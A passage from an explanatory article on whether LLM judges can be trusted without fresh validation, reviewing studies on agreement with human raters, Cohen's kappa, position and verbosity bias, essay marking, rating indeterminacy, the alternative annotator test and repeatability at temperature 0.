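# Can the Reliability of LLM Judges Be Taken for Granted? The Evidence on Judge Failures

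## What an LLM judge is, and the argument for trusting one

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, that is instructed to score, rank or classify the output of another AI system. Researchers call the practice LLM-as-a-judge, and some companies call the judge an autorater or autograder. The practice spread in 2023, after chatbots had begun to write long free-form answers that older automatic measures could not grade. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its overlap with a reference text, but a request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no single reference answer. Human raters can grade such answers, but they are slow and cost money. Language models have since taken over much of the work. People disagree about whether users can rely on these models' verdicts without a fresh check for each new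 use. The disagreement is over a chain of assumptions that users of judges seldom state.

### What a judge receives and returns

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe a judge as a function that takes the item to evaluate, the criteria, the type of comparison and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, and may add an explanation or suggestions for improving the item.

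In pairwise judging, the model sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A explains that starch recrystallises more quickly in the cold, answer B attributes the staling to dry air, and the judge returns "A".

In pointwise judging, the model scores or labels a single answer. Given only answer B and a scale of 1 to 10 for accuracy, the judge might return a 4.

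In reference-based judging, the prompt also contains a correct answer. For example, a chatbot is asked how long a train journey takes if it leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:20. It answers "150 minutes", and the reference answer is "2 h 30 min". The judge marks the chatbot's answer correct, but a program that compares the two strings would find no match.

Pairwise judging of every system against every other takes n(n−1)/2 match-ups for n systems, or 45 for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred, whereas pointwise judging needs one score per answer. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more when the judge model changes. They also had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the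 default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand. The sample is small and the model dates from 2023, but the drop is large and only the prompt changed.

An LLM judge is best understood as the model together with its prompt, its rubric (the written criteria) and its parser (the software that extracts the verdict from the model's text). The parser can matter as much as the rest. When Zheng and colleagues used a small open model, Vicuna-13B, as a judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs broke the required format, depending on the prompt. The model often stated in ordinary prose which answer was better, but the parser failed to extract the verdict.

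LLM judges are now used in several settings, and the consequences of an error differ widely between them. Benchmarks use them to grade open-ended answers. In Arena-Hard, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it, GPT-4 compares each system's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline system, and leaderboards rank models on such scores. In training, a judge's verdicts can serve as the reward for a new model, which may then pick up the judge's tendencies. Safety researchers use judges to label answers as harmful or harmless, and companies use similar classifiers to screen what users type in real time. Google Cloud markets an evaluation service that scores large datasets in batches and also evaluates agents in production, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

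### The 80% figure

Much of the trust in judges goes back to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models, from LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. In the abstract, the researchers described the result as "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". They also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, and found 87% agreement.

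These percentages leave out every tie. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order. They calculated agreement over all votes, and again over only the votes in which both judges named a winner. The first-turn results on MT-Bench were as follows:

| Who is compared | All votes, ties included (chance: 33%) | Clear votes only (chance: 50%) |
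|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| Claude-v1 and a human | 54% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |

GPT-4 matches people under either count, which supports the original claim. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did as well as GPT-4 on clear votes. But in a separate test with pairs of near-identical answers, it gave a consistent verdict in only 23.8% of cases when the answers were swapped, and favoured whichever came first in 75%. The clear-vote figure doesn't reflect this inconsistency because it leaves out verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped. It covers 648 of 1,341 comparisons for Claude-v1 and 859 of 1,343 for GPT-4.

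A judge that always sides with the majority will match people more often than people match each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore treated the agreement between individual humans and the human majority as the ceiling for GPT-4. On clear votes that ceiling was 90%. GPT-4's 85% was higher than the rate at which humans agreed with each other but below the ceiling, so it did not exceed human performance.

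Agreement also varied with the gap between the models, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. An average over six models of very unequal ability includes many easy pairs, but agreement is closer to 70% when comparing two good models of similar strength.

### Four properties that one number can blur

A judge that always picks the first answer will agree with people on 50 of 100 pairs if people prefer the first answer in 50 pairs and the second in the other 50.

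This judge has perfect repeatability, also called test-retest reliability, which is the degree to which a judge gives the same verdict when shown the same input again. It has no validity, which is the degree to which the verdict tracks the quality the user wants to measure, because it ignores quality. Its position bias, the tendency to favour an answer for its place rather than its content, is as large as possible. Swapping the two answers changes the winner in every pair, a flip rate of 100%. It agrees with people 50% of the time.

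That last figure depends on how the pairs are ordered. If the stronger system comes first in most of them, so that people prefer the first answer in 70 of the 100, the same judge reaches 70% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is zero in both cases.

A judge that always picks the longer answer would look much better. It is just as repeatable, and its flip rate is zero because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change which one is longer. If people tend to like long answers, it will also agree with them fairly often. But it still has a bias, known as verbosity bias, which a swap test cannot detect.

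Measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with whether a score represents the concept behind it, distinguishes random error, which varies between repetitions, from systematic error, which does not. A score can contain both, but repeating a question exposes only random error. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use judges, adds that valid scores must have a meaningful interpretation in terms of a specified concept. If a judge is asked to score "quality" with no further explanation, there is no definite concept against which to assess the validity of its scores.

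*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) defines validity by two conditions. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and changes its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. Both conditions are necessary, because a pointwise judge that gave every answer a 7 would be useless even though it fully satisfied the first.

The word "reliability" causes confusion in this literature. In ordinary speech, a reliable judge is one whose verdicts people can depend on. Measurement theorists use the word only for repeatability, while *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses it to cover validity, resistance to bias, the independence of several judges' errors, and how well an outsider can audit the procedure. Even Chehbouni and colleagues are not quite consistent, since they assign systematic error to validity in their framework but later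 count position and verbosity bias as failures of reliability. A finding that judges "are reliable" may therefore mean only that their verdicts are repeatable.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using a judge without a new check rarely appears in print as a complete argument. Assembled from the claims that people make for judges, it runs like this:

1. Judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.
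2. That agreement reflects the quality of the answers.
3. Agreement shown on one task holds on the next.
4. The errors that remain cancel out in the aggregate.
5. Better models remove whatever is left.

Therefore, nobody needs to check a judge anew for each use.

The MT-Bench study tested the first premise for one kind of task. The second is a separate claim, because a judge and a human rater may agree for a poor reason, such as a shared preference for longer answers or a more confident tone. Their agreement would then not show that the winning answers were better.

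The third premise is that the result extends beyond chat. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety, and they expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a different prompt. That was a reasonable expectation in 2023, but their data could not test it.

The fourth premise is true of some errors and false of others. Suppose system A gives the better answer on 45% of questions and system B on the other 55%. A judge that gets a random fifth of all verdicts wrong will report a win rate of 47% for A (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2), so B still leads. Now suppose the judge errs on a fifth of B's wins and none of A's, perhaps because it favours A's writing style. It will report 56% for A. This second judge makes fewer mistakes than the first but reverses the ranking, and adding more questions would only make the wrong ranking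 look more certain. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) warns of a related problem, that the statistical methods used to turn verdicts into league tables, such as the Elo system from chess, can produce orderly rankings from verdicts that do not reflect true preferences.

There is decent evidence of the trend behind the fifth premise, as stronger models made better judges in two studies. In a 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. *Judging the Judges*, by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, compared thirteen judge models and found reasonable alignment with people only among the best and largest, whose scores still differed from human scores by up to five points. But for the premise to hold, improvement must remove the remaining errors in every use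 that matters, and must do so before the judge is used.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. A judge may still work well on the task it was tested on even if its agreement does not carry over to new tasks. But if agreement does not reflect quality, extending it to new tasks or averaging over more questions does not help.

### The case for judges

Defenders of LLM judges have strong arguments, starting with cost. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for 20 questions, or $1 a question. Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with another paper, put the price of a single evaluation at about $0.001 with a mid-tier model and about $0.015 with the strongest frontier configuration in the comparison. The tasks and years differ, but these figures suggest that LLM judges are roughly one to three orders of magnitude cheaper. A developer who changes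 a product every week can run a judge on every version. Hardly anyone could afford to hire people that often, so relying on human raters alone would leave some versions untested.

In MT-Bench, two educated human raters who compared the same pair of answers and each picked a winner disagreed about one time in five. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated thousands of ways to divide a rating budget. They concluded that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion generally takes more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were split between items and raters in a way that suited the measure. At a dollar each, roughly the MT-Bench rate, those ratings would cost $1,000 per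 evaluation, while the same number of verdicts from an LLM judge would cost $1 to $15.

Commercial rating can also fall well short of the expert panel that "human judgment" suggests. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, reported that in December 2024 a contractor told people rating Google's Gemini model to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and to rate the parts they understood. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. An LLM judge that is worse than a careful specialist may still well match the ratings a company would otherwise have bought.

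Zheng and colleagues also showed voters GPT-4's reasoning when their votes differed from its own. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have covered things they had missed, or its fluency may have persuaded them. The study had no independent standard of correctness, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Cost, scale and human error are strong reasons to use LLM judges, but much weaker reasons to think nobody needs to check them. The low price per verdict leaves enough money to pay for a few hundred human labels on each new task. Human error also weakens the argument's first premise, which uses human raters as its standard. The noisier their votes, the less a judge's agreement with them proves.

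### Who doubts it, and why

Chehbouni and colleagues make this point. Their position paper reviews commonly cited studies and reports no new experiment, so it can show where evidence is missing but not how often judges fail. They observe that early work defended LLM judges by appealing to convergent validity, the principle that a new measure can be trusted if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. This argument works only if the established measure, here human evaluation, is sound. A survey they cite, covering twenty years of human evaluation, found vague instructions to raters and criteria that were defined inconsistently or not at all.

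Chehbouni and colleagues' best example is SummEval, a collection of human ratings of news summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The human raters used a written definition of fluency and scored it from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries side by side. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges against those ratings. One kept the definition but described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The judges' scales included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and no judge saw five summaries at once. Even if the judges' scores correlate highly with the human ratings, it is hard to say what both are measuring.

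The paper also gives other reasons to doubt that agreement shows quality. Judges often substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt, and they conflate distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Their explanations sound plausible, but the studies that praised these explanations had not examined whether they reflected how the model reached its verdict. The judges' training data may have included public benchmarks, in which case a good result on those benchmarks is weak evidence of how judges perform on new material. On cost, Chehbouni and colleagues compare judges to Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers also welcomed it as cheap and scalable, but its data quality later declined. Chehbouni and colleagues do not want judges abolished, and they write that, with proper checks, judges could make longer and more realistic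 evaluations possible and could spare people from reading traumatic material.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, raise a similar doubt in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They read the earlier studies as showing that the reliability of judges "cannot be taken for granted", and built software that alters answers in known ways to test whether a judge's verdict responds as it should. None of the four judges they tested was uniformly reliable across four benchmarks, though they drew only 10 to 16 items from each. They argue that a single agreement figure from a small validation set gives little idea of how a judge will react to a paraphrase or a change of layout, and that few benchmark reports include any such test.

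Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports on guidance from October 2026 by Google, which sells automated evaluation. Drawing on published research, Google rejects the assumption that AI evaluation is more objective than human judgment and recommends a three-part audit. In the first part, teams should run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary; large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. In the second, they should compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using measures that correct for chance, because raw agreement can hide leniency. If 95 of 100 test answers are sound, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts on 95 but catches none of the five bad ones.

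The last part of the audit is to use more than one judge. Separate judges can each score a single criterion, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy. At least two different models can also score the same output, so that disagreement flags a possible error. This second check depends on the models making different mistakes. If both favor long answers, they will agree and the check will miss the bias.

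## Agreement with human raters

The first premise is that LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Most of the evidence for it consists of agreement rates, the share of items on which a judge and a human give the same label. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and how much depends on how common each label is.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that luck alone would produce:

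κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. p_e equals the judge's share of each label times the human's share of that label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose an LLM judge and a human each mark two sets of 100 answers as sound or faulty, and they agree on 86 answers in each set. Each of them marks 50 answers as faulty in the first set and 10 in the second.

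| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the answer sound | 43 | 83 |
| Only the judge marks it sound | 7 | 7 |
| Only the human marks it sound | 7 | 7 |
| Both mark it faulty | 43 | 3 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |

In the lopsided set, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the judge's 86% agreement is just four percentage points above chance. It caught only three of the ten faulty answers.

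However, a low kappa can reflect the dataset's mix of labels rather than poor judging. A judge that correctly labels 86% of sound answers and 86% of faulty ones has a kappa of 0.72 if half the answers are faulty, but about 0.48 if a tenth are. This makes it risky to compare kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels.

*ContextAdapt* (2026), a benchmark of how language models adapt to context, measured agreement between two LLM judges rather than between a judge and a person. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, but their kappa was only 0.453. On a second dataset, they agreed on 83.7% of verdicts, but their kappa was higher, at 0.491. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 83% on the first dataset and 68% on the second.

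Researchers do not agree on what counts as a good kappa. *Replacing Judges with Juries* classes a kappa above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong, while 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" on a scale common in medical statistics.

### The gap between agreement and kappa

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe their study, *Reliability without Validity*, as the largest systematic evaluation of LLM judges to date. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments, including repeated runs and runs with the two answers swapped. The models date from April 2024 to March 2026.

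The researchers tested the judges on three benchmarks: 2,391 pairwise comparisons with expert human votes from MT-Bench, 350 items labelled for objective correctness from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer from RewardBench. All models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word each time. The researchers also suppressed step-by-step reasoning where they could, partly because long reasoning can use up the space for the verdict. The results therefore may not hold for judges that reason first, an approach that helped GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' maths test.

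On MT-Bench, every judge's agreement rate was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with an agreement rate of 0.849.

An agreement rate of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.511 only if chance agreement is 69%. That would require very lopsided labels, and the paper describes MT-Bench's labels as balanced. If chance agreement is one half, kappa is 0.70. If it is one third, the baseline the paper itself uses for MT-Bench's three labels (A wins, B wins, tie), kappa is 0.77.

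The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The paper's agreement rate excludes comparisons that people called ties. Its kappa is calculated from all the human labels, which must include ties for the one-third baseline to make sense. With that baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 implies that it agreed with people on about 67% of all comparisons. Excluding ties would then account for roughly half of the 34-point gap, and chance correction for the other half. GPT-4's agreement rate in Zheng and colleagues' study also fell sharply when ties were counted.

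RewardBench offers a check on this explanation, because each of its pairs has a preferred answer and there are no human ties to leave out. The researchers also randomised the order of the answers, so chance agreement should be close to one half. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement rate of 0.956 then converts to a kappa of 0.91, and the paper reports 0.898. For the weakest judge, Qwen 3 8B, the formula gives 0.66 and the paper 0.616. The figures nearly match, as they should if both cover the same items. (JudgeBench shows a mismatch like MT-Bench's: Gemini's 0.964 converts to 0.93, against a reported 0.841.)

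Norman and colleagues explain the smaller gap on RewardBench differently. They argue that balanced labels raise chance agreement, so the gap is largest on MT-Bench. This is backwards, because when two raters use the labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is lowest if the labels are balanced, as the example above shows.

Their advice to report kappa next to the agreement rate is still sound, as long as both come from the same items. The treatment of ties can also change how judges compare. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same agreement rate on MT-Bench, 0.845 and 0.843, but their kappas of 0.486 and 0.440 ranked them third and thirteenth out of 21. One probable reason is that DeepSeek's verdicts matched the human ties better.

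Human raters on this benchmark do no better than the best judge's kappa of 0.511, even though that figure looks poor. In Zheng and colleagues' data, two people agreed on 63% of all votes, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined 120 MT-Bench comparisons rated by three experts. The experts agreed 66% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.49. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. The samples differ, and the two kappas are not quite the same measure, but the best judges appear to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, so the first premise still holds for chat answers of this kind after correcting for chance.

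### High agreement with the wrong scores

People often disagree about chat answers, which makes it hard to tell a judge's mistakes from differences in taste. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem by using 400 trivia questions that had known answers. Nine models, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered the questions. The judges saw each answer next to the reference answers and replied "correct" or "incorrect". Three people graded a sample of 1,200 answers, and on average each matched the majority 98.5% of the time.

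The researchers dropped Cohen's kappa because of known theoretical problems and measured agreement with Scott's pi instead. Both use the same formula, but Scott's pi averages how often the two raters use each label before calculating chance agreement. A judge that marks far more answers correct than people do therefore gets a lower value from Scott's pi than from kappa.

Almost every judge had a high agreement rate, so the rate did little to separate good judges from bad ones. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59. The best judge, Llama-3 70B, had a Scott's pi of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for people. In this test, the first premise failed even for the best judges of the time, on a task that people found easy.

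A judge with high agreement could also give a model the wrong overall score. In some cases, the share of answers that the judge marked correct differed from the human figure by 10 to 20 points. This happens when most of the judge's errors go in the same direction. Suppose people accept 200 of 400 answers, a score of 50%, and a judge disagrees with them on 60, which makes its agreement rate 85%. If the judge wrongly accepts 30 answers and wrongly rejects 30, it also gives the model 50%, but if it wrongly accepts all 60, it gives the model 65%.

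The example also shows that the error in the score can never exceed the share of answers on which judge and human disagree. Thakur and colleagues write that judges with more than 90% agreement could still be more than 10 points off, but this is impossible if both figures cover the same answers.

Most of the judges leaned towards marking answers correct. Thakur and colleagues fitted a simple model in which a judge either gives the right verdict or guesses. They estimated that when Llama-3 70B guessed, it marked the answer correct 90% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 69% of the time. The judges had particular trouble with incomplete answers. For example, a model asked to name the five Tudor monarchs apart from Lady Jane Grey might reply "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which leaves out the numerals that identify the last three. The human graders marked such answers wrong,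 but GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of them, compared with 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing.

Some weak judges still ranked the nine models well. Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of just 0.66, but its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.98. A plain text search for the reference answer did as well, at 0.99. A judge can score models inaccurately and still rank them correctly if it is equally strict with all of them. The nine models also differed widely in ability, which made them easier to rank than close competitors would be. All of these judges are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but a current judge could also agree often with human raters and still give inaccurate scores.

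### Essay marking

Schools and testing companies were comparing automatic and human marks long before LLMs, and they usually use quadratic weighted kappa. Ordinary kappa counts a 4 in place of a 5 as the same size of error as a 1 in place of a 5. The quadratic version squares the difference between the two marks, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the marks to the average squared difference expected by chance. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), testing programmes generally accept values above 0.70 and regard values above 0.80 as strong.

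Weighted kappa depends on how widely the marks are spread. Suppose a judge is one point off on half the essays and exact on the rest. If the judge and the human both spread their marks evenly from 1 to 5, weighted kappa is 0.875. If both give half the essays a 3 and the other half a 4, it is zero, although the errors are no larger.

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) encountered this problem with real essays, where human and LLM marks both bunched around the average, so it also reported how often two marks were within one point of each other. That measure has the opposite weakness, because on a scale of 1 to 5, a judge that gives every essay a 3 is within one point of every human mark except the 1s and 5s.

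In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. They recorded a quadratic weighted kappa for 38 of the studies, with values from 0.00 to 0.97, and a correlation for another 22, with values from 0.05 to 0.91. Most of the weighted kappas were above 0.30, but many were below 0.70. Correlations tended to be somewhat higher, partly because they ignore systematic differences in severity. For example, a judge that marks every essay two points lower than the human raters do correlates perfectly with them, even though it never gives the same mark.

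Agreement between LLMs and human raters on essay marks could vary as much within a study as between studies. One study found weighted kappas from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and dataset. Another found correlations from 0.05 to 0.83 across models. An average would hide most of this variation, and Li and colleagues did not calculate one because the studies measured and reported agreement in such different ways.

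They offer four explanations for the spread:

- The studies covered different pupils, languages and kinds of writing.
- They used different models, prompts and rubrics.
- They reported different measures, and some gave only their best result while others gave an average or a full range.
- The human marks varied in quality, so low agreement may be the fault of the people.

The synthesis cannot show how much each of these matters, because few conditions varied one at a time. In its studies, GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and agreement was higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and sample essays. Studies of standard public datasets also tended to report higher agreement than studies of ordinary classroom work. This may be because the public essays are more uniform, but Chehbouni and colleagues' concern about training data also applies, since a model may have been trained on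 those essays and their marks.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the most common models in the 65 studies, so the lowest values probably understate what current models can do. But *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. It also reviews studies that found systematic errors. In one, LLM marks clustered in the middle of the scale. In another, on undergraduate psychology essays, the LLM was more lenient than instructors with weak work and harsher with strong work. Such a judge could rank students roughly correctly and still narrow the gap between a pass and a distinction.

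### When more than one rating is defensible

Human raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is toxic because the instructions allow either answer. The usual way to validate a judge hides such disagreement, because researchers reduce several human ratings of each item to a single "gold" label, often by majority vote, and count how often the judge matches it.

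*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how choosing a judge by its agreement with human raters can favour the wrong one. This can happen when raters have to pick one label although they consider two reasonable. People may settle such cases one way and an LLM the other.

Suppose 20 of 100 comments are borderline, and people who must pick one label call all 20 "not toxic". Judge A rates all 100 comments as people do, including the 20 as borderline, but labels those 20 "toxic" when it must pick. Judge B rates the 20 as clearly harmless. Judge A's labels match people's on 80% of comments and judge B's on 100%. But judge A is the better filter for a website that wants to remove anything a reasonable person could find toxic.

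When forced to choose, a group that considers a comment harmless and a group that considers it borderline but leans towards "not toxic" give identical answers, so collecting more forced choices will not reveal the difference. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices reveal what people think only when the options cover every combination of labels that a rater might find reasonable. They suggest letting raters tick every label they consider reasonable (a "response set"). Alternatively, researchers can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are defensible.

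In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings without it. Decisions to allow or block an item based on a single human rating differed from those of the full population of raters 30% of the time. Raters' careless mistakes affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did. The simulations rely on the researchers' own model of how people rate, so they show how validation can go wrong but not how often it does.

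Guerdan and colleagues also compared five LLMs on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same allow-or-block decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. When they assumed 30% would, the figures were 55% and 84%. Which model was the better filter therefore depended on the assumption, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the higher ordinary agreement rate in both cases.

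The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected through validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The gap should be small on tasks where nearly every item has one defensible answer, such as Thakur and colleagues' trivia questions.

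### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these measures tells a researcher whether a judge is good enough to use. A kappa of 0.5 may be close to the human level on MT-Bench, but it would be dismal on trivia. Calderon and colleagues propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer by comparing the judge with individual people. They call it the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items, and works as follows for tasks with fixed labels:

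1. Set one rater aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the LLM, and what share gave the same label as the absent rater.
2. Count the items on which the LLM matched the others at least as well as the absent rater did, and the items on which the absent rater matched them at least as well as the LLM did. Ties count for both.
3. Give the LLM a head start, called ε, because it is cheaper than a person. The authors suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. Then test whether the LLM's share of items is significantly larger than the rater's share minus ε.
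4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the fact that several tests give more chances of a false positive.
5. If the LLM wins against at least half of the raters, it passes.

Suppose an expert and an LLM both rate 100 items. The LLM matches the other raters better on 10 items, the expert does so on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the LLM's share is 85% and the expert's is 90%. The expert's 5-point lead is smaller than the LLM's 20-point head start, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the LLM wins. If the expert did better on 25 items and they tied on 65, the expert would lead by 15 points. That is still within the head start, but with 100 items the result would not be significant (p is about 0.2), so the LLM would not win.

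Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the prompt contained no examples, almost all the models passed on four datasets, including restaurant reviews and yes-or-no questions about climate articles. None passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries.

The MT-Bench result seems to contradict the finding that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. GPT-4o was at least as close to the remaining raters as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items, but it did not win against any of the three experts, even with the 20-point head start. Resampling the same data to create larger samples did not change the outcome. However, each comparison had only about two expert ratings, so the standard was usually one other person's opinion. The test also puts the burden of proof on the LLM,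 whereas similar agreement rates show only that no large difference appeared. GPT-4o's failure therefore means only that the test did not show it could replace these experts.

Whether an LLM passes depends largely on ε, the margin by which it may be worse than a human rater. When ε was below 0.05, every model the researchers examined failed on every dataset but one, while above 0.3 nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, for instance by the cost of human raters or the harm a wrong label would do. A pass therefore means that the LLM is at most a chosen margin worse than most raters, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as they are.

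A judge can also do well on the new test by repeating the most common score when the data are lopsided, a problem kappa was designed to avoid. This happened on SummEval, where Mistral's small open model had the lowest correlation with the human scores, at 0.12, but the best result on the new test's measure. People had given 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral's model also gave mostly top scores, while the other models gave them only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight and recommend testing each criterion separately. Most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency.

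The test also takes the raters' shared opinion as its standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on tasks with fixed labels, the ideal judge under their procedure always predicts the majority vote. A judge that shares the raters' biases can therefore pass. Calderon and colleagues advise using experts as raters where possible. For cases where only one expert is available, they offer a variant in which the LLM passes if it matches the expert's labels more closely than non-experts do.

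## Repeatability and internal consistency

The second premise is that agreement with people reflects the quality of the answers. For this to hold, a judge must at least be consistent. If it is given the same prompt and the same two answers twice and picks a different answer each time, at least one verdict is wrong.

### Why identical input can produce different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. At temperature 1, the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so a judge that gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40% will return "B" in about four runs out of ten. At temperature 0, the software picks the most probable token, so every run should return "A".

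In practice, verdicts can vary even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three-digit precision, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Providers process many users' requests in batches, which can change this order. Some large models also send each token through only some of their parts, and the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) names these mechanisms, along with hardware changes, as likely causes of variation at temperature 0, but does not test them separately.

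Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, which is more likely when the two answers are close in quality. If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, one changed word early on can also affect everything after it.

### How often verdicts change

Suppose a judge compares the same two answers ten times and picks A eight times and B twice. Two of the ten runs, or 20%, differ from the most common verdict. Ten runs also form 45 pairs, and 16 of those pairs (8 × 2) contain one A and one B, so 36% of pairs disagree. Researchers have called both measures a "flip rate", and others use the same name for how often the verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped.

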